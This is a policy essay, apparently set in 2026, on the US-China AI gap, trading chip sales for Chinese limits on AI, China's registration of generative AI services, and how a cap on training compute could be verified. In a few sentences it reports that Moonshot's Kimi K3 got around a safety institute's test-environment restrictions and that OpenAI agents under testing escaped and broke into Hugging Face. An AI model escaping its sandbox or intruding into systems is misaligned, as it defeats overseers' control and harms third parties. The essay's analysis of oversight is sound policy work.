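Estimates also go out of date quickly. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. That is a gap of 28%. Some of the increase is real, because American companies had released stronger models, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its methods. K3 had scored 57 in July, and its improved successor is unlikely to be worse.

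The highest estimate, nine months, is more a forecast than a measurement. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to that length as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. Most estimates based on a broad set of tests fall between four and eight months, so about six months is a reasonable central figure for 2026. The gap was probably smaller for web development and larger for difficult maths and hacking.

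None of these figures measures how long Chinese developers would need to catch up if American companies stopped. scaling01 tries to estimate this by extending the trend on Epoch's index, which would have Chinese models matching Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its April 2026 release. Extending Moonshot's own trend gives 8.6 months. Both estimates assume that past growth continues, which is doubtful now that the US has restricted overseas rentals.

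### Whether limits on a few companies would be enough

The case for limiting only the leading Chinese developers is that only a few can compete near the frontier. The November scores partly support this. Moonshot's K3 scored 157.4, and the best models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 155.6, 155.3 and 155.1. If Moonshot alone accepted a limit and stopped improving its models, the best Chinese model without a limit would be 1.8 points behind K3, or about a month and a half at the frontier's usual rate of progress. Limiting one company would achieve very little, so a limit would have to cover at least these four.

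These four companies have also changed places in the rankings often. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek and Alibaba took the Chinese lead from each other three times between January and July 2025. One of those changes involved a difference of 0.02 points, while the index's margin of error is several points. Any agreement that named the current leader would therefore rely partly on noise.

Even a limit on all four might not last. ByteDance has more users than most of them and rents advanced chips abroad, and Tencent could also afford to expand. Moonshot has already published K3's weights, so a company outside the agreement could post-train K3, as Moonshot did to make K3.1 Pro.

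China's national CFC quotas solved a similar problem by covering every legal producer. An equivalent rule for AI would limit every training run above a certain size, whoever carried it out. It would have applied to Xiaomi and Meituan as soon as they entered the industry, if their training runs were large enough.

The number of companies that supply computing power might matter more than the number that build models. Moonshot needed at least two cloud providers to train K3, and reportedly depends on Alibaba for much of the capacity to run the model. After illegal production of CFC-11 resumed, China began monitoring its raw material, carbon tetrachloride, as well as the factories. Chinese regulators could similarly monitor large data centres without predicting which developer would come next.

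The Qingyang contract shows how regulators might miss some chips. If the documents are right, 32 restricted servers passed from a drinks seller to a drone distributor, neither an obvious company to inspect. Those servers alone could not train a model of K3's size in a useful time, and many such clusters would need fast connections between them to work as one. Regulators would therefore be more likely to find a frontier training run than Chinese inspectors were to find every CFC-11 workshop. But they would be less likely to notice someone post-training a published model on a few hundred chips.

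## Chip sales as a payment for accepting limits

A Chinese cap on large training runs would need Beijing's consent. Rich countries won China's consent to the CFC phase-out partly by funding it, but a fund of that size would mean little to a company like Alibaba. Advanced chips might be a better incentive, because Chinese developers are short of them and American companies design the best ones. The US government has reopened some chip sales to China since 2025, so there is already evidence of how Beijing responds to such an offer.

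### What each government asked for, 2025–2026

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, its export-compliant chip for China. It reversed the ban in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to talks over China's exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. The government then let Nvidia sell the H20 and AMD sell its MI308 in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

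In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 on the US government's TPP measure. AMD could sell its comparable MI325X. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the government would take 25%. The government collects this as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of the seller's shipments to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers,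 and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

None of these conditions restricted the models that buyers could train. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Donors to the Multilateral Fund paid Chinese factories to close, whereas Chinese companies paid for the chips and the US government took a share.

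Washington mainly wanted minerals from Beijing. Under the 2025 trade truce, the Trump administration held off new technology curbs in exchange for a steady flow of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, American negotiators also pressed China to buy more farm goods, according to Outlook India's *A New AI Dialogue, An Old Chip War*. Chinese officials warned against further chip restrictions.

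No reported version of these bargains included a limit on AI. Officials could easily have linked chip sales to AI limits, since China and the US held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to the Global Times. But the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Nvidia even consulted Chinese companies on the conditions of sale. In December 2026 an Nvidia lawyer told members of Congress that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia early in the year, and that Nvidia had then asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments. Both suggested edits, and the lawyer explained their position to US agencies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It is unclear whether the department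 adopted any of the edits. In principle, officials could have used the same channel to propose safety tests.

### Beijing's response

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the companies had asked to sell. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. But *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong.

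By then the main obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. According to a July report in The Information, Beijing was willing to let Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others buy a limited number of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to run their finished models mainly on Chinese chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

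The estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips would cost $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

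Three days later, after returning from Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. He attributed the small sales to a "paucity of orders" as China built its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His explanation is misleading if it means that Chinese companies did not want the chips, because they wanted more than their government would let them import. CNA reports that the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules.

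### Proposals to trade chips for safety rules

Several researchers have proposed making access to chips depend on following safety rules. The most detailed plan, O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), proposes an agreement led by the US and its allies. Members would hold all frontier AI in their territory to common safety standards, which an international body would set and national governments would enforce. Countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, for example through subsidized use of frontier models, computing capacity to run them, or cash. Members would also keep high-risk models, and the chips and cloud computing needed to build them, away from outsiders. A government that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software.

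*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a simpler bargain, a Secure Chips Agreement similar to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

Other proposals would build the condition into the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests extending the logic of the 15% deal, so that manufacturers could sell to more countries if their chips contained safety controls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes controls that might, for instance, prevent a chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

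*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews other ways to get countries to join an agreement. Claire Dennis and her colleagues think that sharing AI resources could attract countries far from the frontier, and perhaps also leading countries that want a larger share of the world market. Robert Trager and his colleagues propose that members refuse to import AI-related goods from countries without certified regulation, much as members of the ozone treaty refused goods containing CFCs.

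China does not fit these plans well. O'Keefe designs benefit-sharing mainly for poorer countries that would otherwise gain little from AI, whereas the Multilateral Fund paid the countries whose future output worried donors most. He leaves open whether only democracies could join, but warns that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless China was a member.

### What chips would be worth to Beijing

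Under the participation condition ($P + T + B \geq C + S$), a payment must cover whatever costs and lost strategic value remain after the other benefits of joining. Chips can count as a payment ($P$) or, if Washington threatens to stop existing sales, as a trade loss avoided ($T$), but the same chips can't count twice. If they are a payment, their value to the Chinese government is roughly:

$$P = f \times r \times V - D$$

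Here $V$ is what the chips would be worth to Chinese companies that could use them freely, and $f$ is the fraction of that value left after the companies obey the agreed limit. The fraction $r$ allows for the risk that Washington stops deliveries, and $D$ is the damage Beijing expects imports to do to Chinese chipmakers.

If Chinese companies could buy H200 servers at the price of a year earlier, they would save about $600,000 a server, or $75,000 a chip. On 200,000 chips that is $15 billion, three times what donors had paid into the Multilateral Fund by November 2023. The true saving would be lower, because scarcity has inflated the current price and legal imports would bring it down. But chips could plausibly be worth more to Chinese companies than any cash fund donors would pay for, and the US would not have to spend public money.

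The H200 sales were a favourable test of the formula because Washington asked for no AI limit, so $f$ was 1, and $C$ and $S$ were zero. Beijing still seems to have wanted only a limited number of chips. The first chips let companies train models that they could not easily train on Chinese hardware, so $V$ was high and $D$ was low. Further imports would have taken customers from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Beijing had no reason to accept a limit in return for more H200s, because BIS had already approved more than Beijing wanted.

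Chips newer than the H200 might be worth more. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips, and the Trump administration refused Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese companies could also get Blackwell chips in other ways. A recent study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The November rule on rented computing power closes one of these routes, which should make a legal supply more valuable.

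Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington offers Chinese companies Rubin chips that are worth 200 to them, and that Beijing values the damage to its own chipmakers at 60. The chips keep 60% of their value under the agreed limit, and Beijing thinks there is an 80% chance that deliveries will continue. The payment is then worth $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 200 - 60 = 36$. If Beijing needs at least 40 to accept the limit, it should refuse. If it thought the chance was 90%, the payment would be worth 48 and it should accept. So Washington's reliability could matter as much as the number of chips it offers.

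The United States has a poor record on reliability. It banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months. Six days after BIS published its H200 policy, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would require licences for exports of certain AI chips, according to Roll Call (2026). Trump's AI adviser opposed the bill because it would restrict the president's freedom to set chip policy. Beijing also has to consider what the next president might do.

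### Paying for restraint with the means to train

Chips help developers do what a limit would restrict, whereas the Multilateral Fund did not give CFC producers more equipment for making CFCs. A factory it paid for in Xi'an made a substitute.

How much chip sales would weaken an agreement depends on the limit. If Chinese developers agreed to test their models before release, extra chips would not matter. If they agreed not to train models above a certain size, the US could offer chips that run finished models well but are poor at training, which would worry Washington least. The H20 was roughly such a chip, with plenty of memory and little computing power. But Beijing wants foreign chips for training. It allowed some H200 imports for that purpose and told companies to run finished models on Chinese chips, so it would value an offer of chips like the H20 least.

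Chips that enforce the rules themselves might avoid the problem. But the designs are still proposals, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that it is hard to write rules for technology that even its developers do not fully understand. People would have to assess the test results for some checks, and governments would probably still have to keep track of the chips. Huawei's chips also wouldn't have the controls. If American chips supply about two-thirds of China's computing power at the end of 2027, as 80,000 Hours expects, the controls wouldn't cover the other third.

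Beijing might not accept such chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor" that would let outsiders control or track it. Nvidia denied that it did. A chip that can stop working under certain conditions would deepen that suspicion, unless Chinese engineers could inspect it and Beijing had a say in its rules.

### Taking the payment back

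A seller cannot recover chips after a buyer breaks its promise. O'Keefe warns that benefit-sharing could be destabilizing if a country could leave the agreement and keep the computing power and models it had received.

The Multilateral Fund faced less risk from a country that stopped cooperating, because plants had to destroy their old equipment and the country would have had to rebuild its factories. An AI developer that pauses keeps its chips and can start again the same day. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and 10,000 H200s running at 40% of that speed could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about a month. Several Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly that many H200s by November.

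Delivering the chips in instalments, as the fund did with its payments, would give China a reason to keep cooperating, provided that its own chipmakers could not fill the gap. If Washington delivered a tenth of the chips every six months, a Chinese government that broke the agreement after two years would keep four-tenths of them but not receive the rest. The chips it kept would also go out of date, so China would gradually fall behind without new ones.

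Conditions on buyers might also be difficult to enforce. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 even though it was on an American blacklist. If that is correct, the US struggled to enforce a simple rule about who could own the chips. A rule about how owners use them would be even harder to enforce.

### Independence and strategic value

The US could reduce $D$ by paying China with goods that strengthen its chip industry, such as chipmaking equipment or advanced memory. The Xi'an plant similarly strengthened China's chemical industry, but foreign CFC suppliers lost little power over China when it opened. If the US helped China make its own advanced chips, it would lose its main way of punishing a later breach.

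Chinese companies care less about independence than their government does. Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Companies might therefore lobby Beijing to accept modest limits in return for chips, as the refrigerator makers' ministry once pressed for the ozone treaty. There is no sign that they have done so, and some of them, including Alibaba and Baidu, also design chips and might not want more foreign competition.

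Strategic value ($S$) is the most serious obstacle because it affects the US as well as China. Donors' payments to CFC producers did not change the balance of power between the donors and China. But if chips are worth a lot to China because they help it compete with the US, each one sold reduces the US advantage. A shipment large enough to make up for China's strategic loss from accepting a limit could then set the US back about as much as it gained from that limit. Both governments could still gain if they feared an accident or an uncontrollable model, since neither would want the other to cause one.

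China would need a smaller payment if American developers were bound by the same limit. Suppose China would lose something worth 50 by capping only its own developers, but would regain 40 if American companies were under an equal cap. $S$ would then be only 10, and a modest payment might be enough. Washington has not offered this. Bessent said in November that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

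Payment may not be necessary for limits that put China at very little strategic disadvantage. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, reportedly without either government paying for it. Chip sales seem most likely to help with moderately burdensome limits, such as testing models before release or withholding the weights of the most capable ones. Chinese companies would lose time, money or users, but Beijing would not have to abandon its effort to catch up with the US.

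### Other payments

Renting computing power to Chinese developers would solve some of the problems with selling chips. The owner can cut off a tenant that breaks the agreement, and can see how many chips it uses and for how long. BIS now decides case by case whether data centres may serve Chinese customers above the threshold, so it could require tenants to test their models before release as a condition of the licence. The November rule does not require this.

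Beijing may also object less to rentals than to imports, since reports of it blocking H200s do not mention similar restrictions on renting. But the easier it is for Washington to end a rental, the less valuable the rental is to the tenant. Chinese developers have just learned that they could lose their rented chips within 90 days, so they would probably keep buying Chinese hardware as insurance.

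Access to American models would be a weaker incentive than chip sales. Chinese companies have their own models, which trail the best American ones by about six months, so subsidized use of Claude would not replace much. Permission to train on Claude's outputs would be worth more, since American developers and security agencies say that Chinese companies already do this without permission. But it would also strengthen Chinese developers, and the US could not take it back, just as it could not take back chips.

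Trade concessions are easier to divide and reverse. In 2026 the two governments identified $30 billion of goods on each side for possible tariff cuts. If American tariffs on the Chinese goods fell by 10 percentage points, Chinese exporters and their American customers would save $3 billion a year between them. But Washington is already using trade concessions to obtain minerals and farm purchases. Beijing can also withhold concessions. It threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to expire later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

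Letting Chinese developers sell their models in the US might work better than chip sales, because it would reward the developers directly. In October Amazon began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to customers of its cloud service. The US government could allow such sales only for models that had passed agreed safety tests, so a developer that stopped cooperating would lose American customers. However, Chinese developers earn most of their money outside the US, and American companies could still download open models from other sites.

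Removing companies from blacklists would cost the US little money, and some companies clearly want it. Alibaba has sued to get off the Pentagon's list, and Z.ai disputes the reasons for its place on the Entity List. There is a precedent for a conditional deal. In 2018 the Commerce Department lifted a ban on American sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, after it paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the department. ZTE could barely operate without American components, so it had little choice. Z.ai has kept releasing competitive models during nearly two years on the Entity List, so it would probably agree to far fewer conditions in exchange for removal.

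## Chinese state licensing of AI services

Chinese regulators would have to enforce any limit on AI that Beijing accepted, whether in return for chips or something else. They already decide which AI services the Chinese public can use. Seven central government bodies issued the basic rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both the internet regulator and the country's main internet censor, runs the system. Much of the system deals with what chatbots write.

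### How a service gets permission

The measures took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including companies that provide their models through an API. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content such as incitement to overturn the socialist system. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, almost certainly including general-purpose chatbots, to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

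Algorithm filing began before the measures, in March 2022, with recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules by three lawyers. In January 2023 the government extended the filing requirement to tools that synthesize text, voices and images.

A company first assesses its own service against a national standard. It then applies through the CAC's local office, and the CAC completes the registration nationally. A product that only calls a model already on the national list needs to register only with the local office. A public product must display the name and registration number of the model it uses.

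By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national registration and 955 products had registered locally, according to the November notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals at the end of 2025 as 748 and 435. The CAC added 133 services to the national list in September and October 2026. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the registration totals do not equal the number of models or companies.

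The measures call this procedure a filing and mention permits separately. In practice it works like a licence, which is why Apple needed the regulator's approval to launch its AI features in China. Regulators can warn providers that break the rules, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked.

### What companies have to test

The current national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It followed a 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English translation, AGORA), which covered training data, the model and the provider's safety measures.

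According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website with guides to AI compliance, the 2025 standard requires a provider to have a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and sets a 5% threshold for contaminated training data. The standard names 31 types of risk, so 2,000 questions spread evenly would come to about 65 for each.

Some of the risks would be familiar to a European regulator, such as bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that others are specific to China, including guidelines on how to answer questions about its political system and history. CSET also points out a clause that requires a security assessment of the hardware and software a model depends on.

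Most of these tests check what a service writes, so a pass is weak evidence about whether a model could help somebody break into a power grid or would stay within its instructions while working alone. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Two thousand questions about content would be unlikely to reveal that kind of behaviour.

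The standard is formally only a recommendation, but CSET describes its requirements as ones companies must adopt, presumably because the regulator expects to see them in an application.

### Rules added since 2025

A mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law followed in January 2026, but its new clause on AI created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. (Concordia AI is a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.)

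In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. In July, separate rules took effect for services that imitate human interaction. One such service is among the 133 new registrations in the CAC's November notice.

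Regulators have been most active in policing content. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a national clean-up campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information.

China still has no general AI law. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, said in July 2026 that it would speed up the work. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said on 3 November that the new rules would cover models from development to use, as well as data and computing power. Wang said that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised them a transition period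 and regulatory "sandboxes", in which they could test products under looser rules.

The government also wants companies to keep expanding. In late November the National Data Administration published a draft that could reduce or remove AI companies' liability for harmful output if they had taken reasonable precautions, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).

### Voluntary commitments and work on frontier risks

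Chinese officials take the possibility of losing control of AI seriously, at least in official statements. A safety framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A revised version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". These statements set no limits on any company.

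Work on frontier risks inside Chinese companies and institutes is mostly voluntary. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers corporate safety commitments and the launch of the China AI Safety & Development Association at the Paris AI summit. The association's founders presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, traces the association to a group of internationally connected Chinese experts and thinks some of them are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks.

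The testing has since become more serious. China's main AI standards body has set up a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed testing institute has extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. When Concordia AI launched the second version of its public monitoring platform in July 2026, it announced that several models had crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*).

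But not everyone treats frontier risks as a high priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* likewise finds that Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable.

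The clearest case of a company taking a precaution on its own is still Moonshot's decision to leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. No Chinese rule is known to have required this, so Moonshot could drop it in its next model.

### What registration does not reach

Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally indefinitely without telling the CAC. This exemption matters more now that models can do more than answer questions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, so a model can do damage before its developer launches it.

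Services offered only to foreigners are also exempt. The rules are harder to apply to published weights. A company that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model has to register the chatbot, but posting the weights online does not seem to count as offering a service. Once the weights are public, the regulator has little power over people who use them privately or abroad.

A draft export rule would close part of this gap. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding advanced AI to the list of technologies that need a licence to leave China. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the rule would cover the core technology of any model that meets one of three tests:

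- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds the condition that the model was trained on "important data", which the government defines by the harm a leak could cause. If that condition applies in every case, the rule is narrower than ChinaTalk suggests.

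Running a covered model on a foreign server would count as an export, so the rule would cover models offered only abroad. It would restrict open weights much less, because technology already in the public domain is exempt and open-source exports would get simplified procedures such as automatic licences. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule is final.

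The ministries began collecting information before the final rule, requiring exporters of the listed technologies to register in advance from 16 October. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases. In July, leaders of Chinese labs said they were under no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

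### Comparison with the CFC quota

Both systems involve a national office that companies must satisfy before they can operate, but they control very different things.

| | CFC production quota | AI service registration |
|---|---|---|
| Unit controlled | Tonnes made per year | A service offered to the mainland public |
| National ceiling | Yes, falling each year | None |
| Number covered | At least 37 CFC and halon factories at first | 1,245 services and 955 local products |
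| Penalties | Illegal plants closed, stocks seized; heavier penalties since 2024 | Warning, order to correct, suspension; prosecution for crimes |
| Outside verification | Yearly checks before payment, UN visits, foreign air measurements | None |

The most important difference is that CFC quotas capped each factory's output, while AI registration does not limit the size of a company's models. A registered company can double the size of its next model and register that one too. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could therefore register every AI service in the country without slowing AI development.

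Most of the registered services are too small to matter for a limit on frontier AI, and probably fewer than twenty companies could attempt a very large training run. Limiting frontier AI is therefore easier than the number of registrations makes it look.

Suspension is a serious penalty for ByteDance, whose chatbot has many users in China. It would have little effect on a developer that earned most of its money abroad, and none on one that had not yet launched its model.

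### A worked example: a limit on training runs

Suppose China and the United States agreed that no company could use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the threshold in both China's draft export rule and a California law. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs so far at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that limit. Beijing could therefore sign without stopping anything its companies are doing today. The limit would start to constrain them as they grew, since Alibaba plans models two to four times the size of its current flagship.

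How many chips would a company need to break the limit? An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers at its peak. If it runs at 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the number needed is:

$$N = \frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 32{,}000$$

At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, these chips would draw about 45 megawatts. A developer that trained mostly with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek does, could use about half as many. If the cluster of 20,000 older Nvidia chips that Alibaba reportedly supplied to Moonshot consisted of H100s, it would take about five months.

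**Registration.** The developer would not have to tell the CAC about the run. If it launched the model to the public afterwards, it would assess the service and register it, but by then it would already have broken the limit. If it kept the model for internal use, it would never have to register. Article 19 does let inspectors ask a provider about its training data and algorithms, and from honest answers they could estimate the operations using a common rule of thumb:

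$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters used per token} \times \text{training tokens}$$

For DeepSeek's V3, the calculation is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is about 3% of the limit. Inspectors have no clear duty to make this calculation, and Article 19 applies only to providers of public services.

**Data-centre approvals.** Local authorities have to approve large construction projects and review their land and electricity use, so a 45-megawatt site would be hard to miss. But they approve only the building, and the same chips could train one huge model or answer questions for millions of users. To enforce the limit, regulators would need to know which customers were using the chips and for how long. Operators already know this, so a law could require them to report any customer that rents more than a set amount. The US rule of November 2026 requires chip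 sellers to ask data centres for similar information.

Beijing decided how many H200s Chinese companies could import in 2026, so it must know fairly well who received the legal ones. It could also ask Huawei for a customer list. These records would omit smuggled chips, but a run of this size would need about 4,000 eight-chip servers, more than a few hidden purchases could supply.

Foreign data centres are the larger gap. Asia Society reports that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips, which developers use through partners abroad. Those data centres don't need Chinese planning approval, and their chips don't pass through Chinese customs. China could still hold its companies responsible for what they train anywhere, but its inspectors would need permission to enter a site in Malaysia. The US could help, because the 32,000 H100s have about 42 times the computing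 power that a foreign data centre can now provide to Chinese companies without a US licence, so American officials should know about any legal run of that size.

China would therefore need a new law, or at least a new regulation, requiring developers to get permission before training any model, including those they do not release. It would also have to count all the training a model received, or a company could stop just below the limit and call the rest an update. The AI law that the NDRC is preparing could include these requirements, since officials say it will cover computing power and development as well as use. Wang's published remarks do not mention a cap.

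Beijing could also act informally. It told companies to hold off buying H200s, and it could tell them not to start a training run. That would be quicker than passing a law, but other governments would have no text to read and could not tell whether officials had later withdrawn the instruction.

### Who could check

Several Chinese bodies could claim authority to enforce the limit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names at least eight involved in AI policy, including the CAC, the NDRC, the ministries of industry and state security, and the army. It describes a similar problem in Washington, where no single institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models. The CAC has the registration system, but counting operations in a data centre differs from checking a chatbot's answers, and the state-backed testing institutes may be better placed to learn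 how to do it.

Foreign governments would have much less information. Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside its AI companies, as Anthropic has advocated in the US. Article 19 also forbids people who take part in inspections from unlawfully disclosing the state and commercial secrets they learn. A Chinese official who gave a foreign agency a developer's training records might break that rule, so the new law would need an exception for treaty inspectors.

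Without inspectors, outsiders would have to rely on indirect evidence. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, but the formula also needs the number of training tokens, which the weights do not reveal, so a developer could understate it. Satellite images could show a 45-megawatt data centre, but not what its chips were doing. For a closed model that a company used only internally, foreign governments would mostly depend on spies or employees willing to talk.

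According to ChinaTalk, counting operations also makes mixture-of-experts models, which Chinese developers favour, look weaker than they are. Moonshot's K3 exceeds the draft's limit of 2 trillion parameters but is well under its limit on operations. A parameter limit would be much easier to verify for open models, but companies could avoid it by building models just below 2 trillion.

Scientists detected China's illegal CFC-11 emissions from outside the country, but other countries could not detect a secret training run this way, so treaty members would have to agree on access in advance.

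### Whether a strong state makes enforcement easier

The Chinese government can make AI companies comply with its decisions more easily than most governments can. The best example is that Beijing held back imports of H200 chips, which Chinese companies badly wanted. Chinese reviewers also forced Meta to undo its completed purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and that Meta had agreed to buy in December 2025. Neither company had much legal recourse.

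In both cases Beijing was protecting Chinese technology. A cap on training would hold that technology back, so by enforcing one, the same officials would be working against a goal they had pursued for years. Their record on chips is therefore good evidence that they could enforce a cap, but it doesn't show much about whether they would.

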